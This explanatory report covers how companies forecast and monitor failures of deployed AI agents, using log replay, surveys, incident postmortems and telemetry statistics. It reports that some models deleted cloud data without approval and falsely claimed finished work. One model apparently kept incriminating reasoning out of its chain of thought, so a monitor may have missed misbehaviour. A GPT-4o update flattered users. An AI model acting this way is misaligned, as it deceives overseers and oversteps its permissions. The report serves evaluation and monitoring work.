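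A simulated response can be plausible but wrong. For example, a simulated order system might report a different delivery date from the real one, and the agent would then be deciding a different case from the one in the original record. The record also helps less when the new agent takes steps that aren't in it, which is when the company most needs to see what the agent would do.

Comparing fault rates is therefore a better check than comparing appearances. OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, though only just within the margin of error. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more high-severity actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees began using the model. This is the most direct evidence that replay can forecast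 how an agent's behaviour will change, but it comes from one comparison of two models inside one company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer high-severity flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor missed, and the replay alone can't show how much. The retailer can largely avoid this problem by grading what its agent did, such as the amount it refunded, rather than its explanations.

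### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on Deployment Simulation, instead used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the fault rates with those in live ChatGPT use.

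The old WildChat conversations were still somewhat informative. Within each category of fault, the five models' rates on WildChat and their live rates had an average rank correlation of 0.57. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Choosing the better of two models by their WildChat rates was correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

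Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for the category of concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader who can't see the chain of thought has trouble telling whether the answer left out uncertainty expressed there.

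Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, which include false claims of finished work and lies about tools, than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across eight categories of misleading conduct, including these six, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and WildChat has few examples of long tasks with tools.

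They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Anthropic's testing tool, Petri, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. But they had no live data from the other developers to check either ranking against, and they acknowledge that their OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models.

Public chats are unlikely to predict how a retailer's refund agent will perform, because they contain none of the retailer's customers, policies or tools. Before a first launch, the retailer has no agent conversations to replay. Old exchanges between its customers and staff would be a closer substitute, although customers may write differently to a machine.

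### Limits for business use

The main forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, as well as traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API that companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. These exclusions removed most of the traffic that resembles a company's invoice processing or customer service.

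The categories are also a poor match for business AI because they measure misbehaviour. An agent that politely and honestly applied the wrong refund policy would score perfectly on most of them. OpenAI describes the method as general enough to estimate any property of a model in use, which is plausible because none of the five steps depends on the type of fault. But the published results don't show how accurately it would forecast business errors. Such errors are often more common than the faults in the study, which would reduce the noise, but they also depend more on tools and company data, which would make a realistic replay harder.

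Replays also can't reliably measure rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. A new kind of fault may go unnoticed even when it appears in a replay. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common fault, and the team ran the audit retrospectively.

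OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a more demanding test of a related monitor for coding agents. OpenAI removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still flagged examples of it. The monitor rated 95% of the high-severity cases as medium or higher, but fewer than half as high. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases with a high rating, so they could have overlooked many of the high-severity cases that the monitor rated lower.

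OpenAI tested its own models, with its own graders, on its private data. The study does report results unfavourable to the method, including the failed comparison with the naive forecast and a copying error in the registered figures that had favoured replay. No outside group appears to have repeated the forecasts, which would require access to OpenAI's data. Outside comment has mostly been about the idea of replaying traffic. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the shift from difficult prompts to production traffic, arguing that typical performance usually matters more.

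### How a company could replay its own logs

The refund agent is in some ways easier to replay than ChatGPT or a coding agent, because it has only a few tools and most of its decisions have a right answer. The retailer would first need complete records of version A's cases, including every message, tool call and tool response. Without the tool responses, it couldn't reconstruct what information the agent had when it made a decision.

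The retailer would also need to restore the data as they were when each request came in. If version A paid a refund in September, the order database now shows that order as refunded, and version B would rightly refuse to pay again. The retailer could save a copy of the relevant order with each request. For payments, it should replace the real tool with a dummy that records the amount and returns a normal confirmation.

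Customers' messages contain personal data, so the retailer needs a legal basis for reusing them and should remove whatever identifies people. Careless removal can spoil the test. OpenAI suspected that its own process for removing identities had made some replies look like fabrications. If the retailer deletes an order number from a message, the agent can't find the order. The agent can still find it if the retailer replaces the number with the same invented one in both the message and the database.

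The retailer should sample from every point where the agent had to respond, because many mistakes happen after the first message. At later points, however, version B has to continue a conversation that already contains version A's replies. If version A promised a refund, version B has to deal with that promise, though it might never have made it. In live conversations, version B will be continuing from its own replies instead.

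A random sample of 5,000 independent decisions would estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. It would be too small to estimate how often refunds go to the wrong person if that happens once in 10,000 decisions. A full month of 50,000 decisions would contain only about five such refunds. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky cases more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. For example, the retailer could replay every request above $500 and one in ten of the rest, then count each of the smaller requests ten times when it calculates the overall rate.

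Replaying version A's logs can't show how version B will handle work that version A never did. If version B is also allowed to arrange exchanges, the retailer needs to test those separately. It also needs separate tests if it is about to change its returns policy or start selling in another country, because new requests will then differ from the logged ones.

Before release, the retailer should write down the replay's forecast for each kind of mistake next to version A's live rate. After release, it should check which was closer to version B's live rate. If the forecasts are no closer than version A's rates over several releases, the retailer should improve the replay or stop running it.

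## Systems that passed their tests and then failed

OpenAI published its forecasts next to the live rates, which few companies do. For other businesses, most of the evidence comes from surveys on whether anything went wrong after a successful test, and from companies' own accounts of particular failures.

### VentureBeat's surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed business and technical leaders in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether, in the past 12 months, their organization had released an agent or language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure in front of customers. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that half of the June respondents said yes, and a quarter said it had happened more than once. The July figures were almost the same, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026),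 a summary by the consultancy Renascence. The August figure was higher, according to Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026).

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Passed internal evaluation, then failed a customer | 50% of all respondents | 49% of all respondents | 61% of those that run evaluations before release |
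| Allow unreviewed production changes, or are building towards them | 66% of all respondents | 75% of those with autonomous agents | 56% of those with autonomous agents |

Part of the rise from 50% to 61% comes from a change in which respondents were counted. The June figure included the 8% who ran no evaluations before release and so could not have had a failure of this kind. Without them, it is about 54%. The remaining seven-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size, even if VentureBeat had drawn them at random.

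VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part rather than being selected at random, and VentureBeat calls the June results directional. Companies that have had trouble with an agent may be more likely to answer a survey about agent reliability, which would inflate the figure. Some companies don't know what caused their failures (6% said so in June), which would lower it.

In June, 5% of respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation. The question asked which limitation most reduced their trust, and the other 95% named one, but someone can name a limitation and still find the tests useful. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that evaluations match real outcomes poorly. By July, according to Renascence, full trust had risen to 13% and that complaint had fallen to 19%, although the share reporting failures had hardly changed. Renascence sees this as growing confidence without evidence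 to support it. But the trust figures represent about eight people in June and 14 in July, from different groups of respondents.

Among organizations with autonomous agents, the share that let agents make some changes to live code or systems based on automated test results alone, or are building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. When organizations without agents are included, the share fell from 66% in June to 47% in August. Among organizations with agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% in a month.

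Plumb considers whether a different mix of respondents explains the fall. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that there was a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations. However, each survey had its own group of respondents, so the results can't show that any organization changed its mind. The two groups also seem to have differed in more than job title, because use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely change their tools that fast.

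### Why these figures don't measure accuracy

The most tempting reading of the 50% figure is that evaluations are wrong half the time. But VentureBeat counted organizations that had at least one failure in a year, not releases that failed. If each release that passes has a probability p of failing in use, and a company makes n independent releases, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

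A company that makes 35 releases a year, each with a 2% chance of failing after it passes the gate, would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.98^35) of answering yes to the survey. A company that makes four releases a year, each with a 16% chance of failing, would have a 50% chance. The survey can't distinguish between these two companies, although the second one's releases fail eight times as often.

The number of releases also affects comparisons between companies. In June, 54% of organizations with at least 2,500 employees reported such a failure, compared with 48% of smaller ones. Larger companies probably release more AI features, so they could report more failures even if their evaluations were better. With only 57 respondents from the larger companies, the difference could also be due to chance.

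In the survey, about 25% of companies reported two or more failures in a year. If every company made 35 releases with a 2% chance of failure each, about 15% would have that many. This suggests that failures are concentrated in some companies, either because those companies release more often or because their gates are worse.

The survey also has no threshold for how bad a failure must be, and VentureBeat counts an incorrect output as a failure. Suppose the retailer's tests predict that version B will get 1% of refund decisions wrong, and after release it does. That is within the retailer's 2% limit, but an agent handling 50,000 requests a month would make 500 mistakes. A manager who had dealt with a customer affected by one of them could reasonably answer yes to the survey question, even though the tests predicted the error rate correctly.

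To estimate the tests' accuracy, VentureBeat would need to ask how many releases passed, how many of those later exceeded a preset failure limit, and how many releases the tests blocked. Individual cases can't provide those numbers either, but they can show why a test missed a particular fault.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI tested the update.

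OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- Experienced staff talked to the model. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
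- A small A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test measured approval, which flattery tends to increase, and the training had the same weakness. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals, combining the scores and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

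For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours honesty under the first set of weights and flattery under the second. If the company then runs an A/B test that also counts thumbs-up ratings, the flattering model will probably win, so the test mostly confirms that the training did what it was set up to do.

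OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem faster than most faults in business software are detected, but many people were exposed to it. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

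A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault before release. For example, OpenAI could have given both versions a set of messages in which the user is mistaken or about to do something rash, and counted how often each version went along with the user. If the old version did so 10% of the time and the new one 20%, about 200 messages per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

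OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. That policy would have stopped the April update, but it could also block good releases, depending on how often expert testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they object to one release in three, always following them would block too many good releases.

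The retailer would repeat OpenAI's mistake if it judged an A/B test on customer ratings alone, because an overgenerous agent like the one in the IBM story could win. It should also check a sample of refunds against the policy during the test, and treat higher ratings combined with higher payments as a warning.

### Anthropic's degraded responses in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. The first, introduced on 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and on 29 August a change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers began to increase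 the number of affected requests.

Anthropic's evaluations during this time did not detect the decline that users had noticed. Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, which discusses the report, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that makes a mistake during a task and then corrects it can still pass a test that grades only the final answer, though a user may find the process slow and confusing.

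The small share of affected requests would have made the fault hard to see in any average. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and the bug lowers this to 70% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points:

0.008 × 20 points = 0.16 points

Detecting a fall that small with 80% probability would take more than 500,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If Anthropic had tested each group of servers separately, about 60 answers from the faulty group and 60 from a healthy one would have been enough to detect the fall from 90% to 70%. The 20-point drop is an assumption, but the advantage of testing each group separately doesn't depend on the exact figure.

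Anthropic learned of the problem mainly from users, and the reports were hard to interpret. According to InfoQ (2025), the decline looked at first like normal variation, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, 24 days after the first bug appeared, but the link to that day's routine server change was not obvious to Anthropic. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made it hard to find examples to reproduce.

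The remedies in *A postmortem of three recent issues* include evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and continuous quality tests on production systems. A test before release could have caught a bug already present in the tested version, but not the effect of a server change made weeks later, so Anthropic needed to repeat its tests on the live system.

The retailer has the same problem if its cloud provider moves the refund agent to different hardware. It should then rerun a small fixed set of requests, even if nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

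### A healthcare agent with plausible answers

*An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, gives an example closer to ordinary business use. Thoughtworks was working with a healthcare analytics platform that let insurance analysts ask questions about claims in plain English. An agent turned each question into a database query and returned the result. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among Medicare Advantage members with congestive heart failure. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people.

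The agent returned a number that looked reasonable, but the reviewer found three mistakes. The agent had included people in Original Medicare, the government-run version. It had also used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that left out newer codes for heart failure, and had started counting a year too early.

The platform's end-to-end evaluation missed all three mistakes because it checked that the query ran and that the result looked plausible. Those checks would catch a broken query or a readmission rate of 300%, but a rate for the wrong patients over the wrong period can easily fall within the normal range. Thoughtworks traced the mistakes to two parts of the system that belonged to different teams. One part held the old clinical definitions and lacked the information the agent needed to tell the two kinds of Medicare apart.

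The reviewer spotted the mistakes in this answer because they had the clinical knowledge to question it. An analyst without that knowledge might have put the number straight into a report. Earlier users may have received similarly wrong figures without noticing, since the old definitions would affect every answer about the same condition.

The simplest test that could have caught this is a set of questions whose answers an expert has worked out independently. If the test's author had used the platform's own list of diagnosis codes to calculate the expected answers, the answer key would have contained the same mistake as the agent, and the agent would have passed. Thoughtworks also recommends testing each layer separately, for example by checking that a request for Medicare Advantage members returns nobody else. This makes it easier to tell which team has to fix the fault, but the company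 has more tests to maintain.

Thoughtworks has an interest in this example because it uses it to introduce its own method for making agents reliable, and the client is anonymous. Still, the mistakes are specific and the explanation is believable. The retailer's agent could fail in the same way if it searched last year's returns policy. It would find the order, apply the old rule correctly and write a clear reply, so a grader that saw only the reply would find nothing wrong.

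### The missing record of correct passes

These cases show that a system can pass serious tests and still fail, but they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens, because companies rarely publish reports on systems that passed their tests and then behaved well.

Published cases don't show how often versions that pass their tests later fail. Suppose that companies release 1,000 versions that passed, 20 of them fail, and companies publish accounts of five of these false passes and none of the successes. The failure rate is 2%, but a reader would also find five cases if the rate were 0.5% and companies published every failure, or if it were 20% and they published one failure in 40. The published record also leaves out almost all false blocks, in which tests stop a version that would have worked, so it may make stricter testing look better than it is.

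Occasionally a report includes enough information to estimate a rough failure rate. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the other four had no comparable fault, one in five updates that passed testing failed in use. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so it is very weak evidence of how good OpenAI's tests were.

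Published cases probably also overrepresent faults that annoy users, compared with faults that benefit them at the company's expense. OpenAI and Anthropic have many users who complain in public, so both had a strong reason to explain their failures. A retailer whose agent overpays some customers has no such pressure, because few of those customers will complain and the retailer may not notice either.

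Better detection can also make a company look worse. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey for the communications company Sinch in which 74% of companies had withdrawn an AI customer service agent. Among companies with the most mature controls, the figure was 81%, which Sinch attributes to their seeing failures sooner.

Hindsight also makes a missing test look more obvious than it was. Before a company knows that its model flatters people, a flattery test is one of many it could run, and most of the others would find nothing. Cases in which the company had some warning, as OpenAI did from its testers and its earlier discussions, are more useful because we can ask why the warning did not lead to a test.

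The retailer can avoid most of these biases in its own records by entering every release when it reaches the gate, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Each entry should give the version, the test results, the decision and the failure limit that will apply after 90 days. After the 90 days, someone fills in the outcome for every release, including those nobody complained about.

A record like this takes a long time to become informative. If one of 35 releases fails in the first year, the estimated failure rate is about 3%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 15%. Five years at that rate would mean five failures in 175 releases, and the interval would still be about 1% to 7%. The retailer will learn faster if it also compares each version's predicted error rate with its live error rate, because even releases that don't fail will then provide a measurement.

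## What live telemetry can and cannot detect

The retailer needs version B's live error rate to complete such a record, but no log contains it. The logs show what the agent did, and a person or a grader still has to decide whether those actions were right. The best evidence for that decision may take months to arrive.

### The records one refund leaves

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, finds the policy clause on damaged goods, pays $40 and sends a reply. Tracing software can record most of this as it happens. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes how LangSmith, a widely used product, stores the input and output of every call to the language model, along with the time and the amount of text processed. The retailer has to get records of what happens afterwards from its complaints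 and accounts departments.

| Record | When it arrives | How closely it tracks real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, delay and software errors | Seconds | Loosely: shows crashes and endless loops, but not wrong decisions |
| Customer's message | Seconds | Loosely: shows unusual requests, but not how well the agent handled them |
| Order and policy text the agent retrieved | Seconds | Fairly closely, if something checks for the wrong order or an old policy |
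| Tool calls, including the payment | Seconds | Closely for mistakes that a fixed rule can recognise |
| Grade for the decision and reply | Minutes to days | Closely, if the grader is accurate and sees the whole case |
| Customer's reaction | Minutes to weeks | Unevenly: customers report refusals more often than overpayments |
| Disputed payments, audits and lost customers | Weeks to months | Most closely, but other causes also affect them |

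The quickest signals are also the easiest to collect. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) criticized existing tools for monitoring delay, memory and errors but not correctness. Some platforms now automatically sample and score live outputs, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), but the paper also judges that few organizations can reliably assess live quality beyond error rates and delay.

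*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reaches a similar view. It draws on three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. Workshop participants complained that telemetry was underused and that logs were scattered across different systems. The report lists these problems but doesn't measure how many failures any method detects.

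Correct answers are often the hardest data to obtain. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dolin and others that found them "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release. Customer feedback is a poor substitute. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

The retailer can make its records more useful by giving each case one reference number across its chat, order and payment systems. It should also log the version of everything the agent used. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording the version of the searchable documents, approvals for changes to the instructions, and signs that a supplier has changed its model. Otherwise the retailer might notice that mistakes had increased but not know what had changed beforehand.

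Live telemetry should count affected customers as well as affected requests. During a 2025 routing fault at Anthropic, at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in any hour, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

### How long sampled grading takes

Because careful grading is expensive, companies usually grade a random sample of live cases. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day and grades 2% of them, or 200. Its failure rate has been 0.5% for a long time and then doubles to 1%. The number of graded cases it needs to detect the rise is:

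cases = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old failure rate and p₁ is the new one. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁. The formula uses a normal approximation and gives about 1,600 cases, or eight days of grading. In 1,600 cases the company would expect eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13 or more.

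| Rise in failure rate | Graded cases needed | Days at 200 a day | Extra failures meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | less than 1 | about 400 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 8 | about 400 |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | 16,000 | 80 | about 400 |
| 0.005% to 0.01% | 161,000 | 800 | about 400 |

When failures are ten times rarer, detecting a doubling in their rate takes ten times as long, so about the same number of extra failures happen in the meantime. Whether sampling is good enough therefore depends on how harmful 400 extra failures would be, since a company could probably tolerate 400 clumsy replies but not 400 refunds to the wrong people.

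In practice, detection often takes longer. If the company doesn't know the old failure rate and must estimate it from an equally large sample, it needs about 3,700 cases from each period, or 18 days of grading after the change. If the rate rises halfway through a checking period, the good days before the rise will partly hide it. With a threshold of 13 failures, the chance of a false alarm is about 6%, so a company that checks a new batch every eight days should expect about three false alarms a year.

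Smaller companies also have to wait longer. The retailer handles 50,000 requests a month, so if it graded 2% of them, it would need about 48 days to grade 1,600. To detect the same rise in eight days, it would have to grade 12%.

A cheap automatic grader can shorten the delay even if it makes mistakes. With the 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity in the earlier example, it would need about 10,000 cases to detect the rise from 0.5% to 1%, because false alarms would obscure most of the change, but it could reach that number in a day by grading every case. This works only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Even then, most of the cases it flags would be false alarms.

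The retailer should use fixed rules wherever it can to catch the rarest and most expensive mistakes. For example, a rule can check whether every refund goes to the account that paid for the order. This could catch the first refund to a wrong account, while a 2% sample would miss any single one 98% of the time.

### Changes in the inputs

The retailer can check what customers are asking without grading any answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a company tested a system on and those the system meets in use. One common measure of it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two mixes of cases are identical and grows as they move apart:

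divergence = sum over types of case of (live share × ln(live share ÷ baseline share))

For example, suppose refund requests change like this:

| Type of request | Baseline share | Share this week | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Damaged item | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| Change of mind | 20% | 40% | 1% |

The divergence is about 0.12, and the mix has clearly changed. But the overall failure rate is 1.9% in both periods because the agent handles late parcels and changes of mind equally well.

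Failures can also increase when the inputs stay the same. If the retailer changes its policy on damaged goods and the agent keeps using the old one, failures on those requests might rise from 4% to 10%. At the baseline mix, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.9% to 3.7%. A shift test can't detect this because customers are still asking the same questions, so the divergence is zero.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends a version of this test for free text. Software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings, then measures how far the embeddings diverge from a trusted baseline. This can detect new kinds of request that don't fit any existing category. The result is harder to interpret, though, because a change in customers' writing style could also raise the divergence.

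Shift tests are fast because they can use all 10,000 cases a day, but they also detect changes too small to matter. If the share of requests in Portuguese rose from 5% one day to 6% the next, the change would be statistically clear (p ≈ 0.002). Yet even if the agent failed ten percentage points more often in Portuguese than in other languages, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The retailer should therefore base its alarm on the size of a shift, and respond first by grading more of the requests that have become more common.

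A company can run the same kind of test on the agent's outputs, for example on the length of replies or the share of requests it refuses. This is one of the few ways to notice an unannounced change to a supplier's model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of developers who reported in 2023 that GPT-4's coding style and the way it followed instructions had changed, although OpenAI had announced no update. It estimates that such changes take from a day to several weeks to detect, and notes that they don't trigger alarms based on software errors. A change in outputs doesn't show that they are worse, since shorter replies might be an improvement.

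### Failures that leave no error

In a silent failure, every part of the software appears to work. Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem* describes a case much like the hospital readmission error, and possibly the same one. The agent again counted people in Original Medicare as Medicare Advantage members. The user accepted the answer at first, and a clinical reviewer found the mistake days later.

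The agent had to combine two databases. One listed the plan as "MedicareAdvantage" and the other as "Advantage". Both kept it separate from Original Medicare, but the agent matched the databases on the broader label they shared, "Medicare", and wrote a query that selected everyone under that label. The query ran without error, the rows had the expected format, and the result was a plausible percentage.

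Thoughtworks divides the agent's work into six steps, from understanding the question to presenting the answer, and lists existing controls for five of them, including clarifying questions, query reviews and checks on data types. The mistake happened in the remaining step, where the agent matched terms between the databases. A clinical reviewer and an AI engineer took weeks to resolve the problem. This is a consultancy's account of its own client work, so outsiders can't check the details, but the same kind of mistake could easily happen in any company whose databases use different names for the same thing.

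Telemetry could have caught this mistake if the platform had logged how many members each query selected and checked the total against the known number of Medicare Advantage members. Thoughtworks recommends writing down the rule that nobody can belong to both plans and having the agent consult it whenever it matches terms. But rules like these catch only confusions that somebody has thought of. To find others, an expert has to review a random sample of cases, including the queries.

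Even companies with many users and extensive tests can take weeks to fix faults of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its programming tool worse:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
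| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

These periods include the time spent on diagnosis and repair, and the first change was a deliberate choice that users disliked. As in 2025, the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

The bug in the second row also showed up in the cost records. It deleted earlier reasoning, so the system could no longer reuse stored work. Anthropic believes this is why users separately complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. A sudden rise in cost per task can therefore be an early sign of a quality fault, though it can also mean that users are giving the tool harder work.

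### Critics that step in during a run

Some monitors try to predict a failure while the agent is still working. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested one that reads telemetry after each step and typically adds less than a millisecond. Its accuracy measure, AUROC (also called AUC), is the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a healthy one. A monitor calibrated on one small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, had an AUROC of only 0.527 on another, Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 0.5. It also raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

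If the retailer changes its agent's language model, it may therefore be left without a working monitor when it most needs one. Adding a language-model judge could help, because the judge and the monitor detected different faults. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent's working information was corrupted. The monitor caught every case of corruption.

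Even an accurate prediction can do harm if the system acts on it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), at the business AI company Writer, demonstrated this in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelled by whether each run succeeded. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

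They compared three agents with and without the critic on HotPotQA, which has questions that require several facts, GAIA, which has assistant tasks such as web research, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table gives success rates without the critic, followed by the best result from four ways of using it:

| Agent's model | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
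|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues report that the largest loss was 26 percentage points, for MiniMax on HotPotQA. MiniMax lost 30 points on GAIA, but that figure is less precise because it comes from only 30 tasks.

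The critic can rescue a run that would have failed, or spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failures it rescues and d the share of successes it spoils, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of failures the critic rescues and d is the share of successes it spoils. Suppose the refund agent fails in 2% of cases, and a critic rescues half of those failures but spoils 5% of the successes. The critic would add one percentage point to the agent's success rate and subtract 4.9. With the same r and d, it would help only an agent that failed in more than about 9% of cases.

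Most of the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. On HotPotQA with Qwen, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions made as often as the critic's. This suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the harm, rather than the critic's choice of when to interrupt. Even a perfect critic that intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail would have raised the success rate on HotPotQA by four to eight points.

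Vasudev and colleagues therefore propose a pilot test. A company runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, counts the rescued and spoiled runs, and uses the critic only if the failure rate is comfortably above the threshold. In their ALFWorld pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. The failure rate was above the 82% threshold, so the pilot predicted a benefit, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 points.

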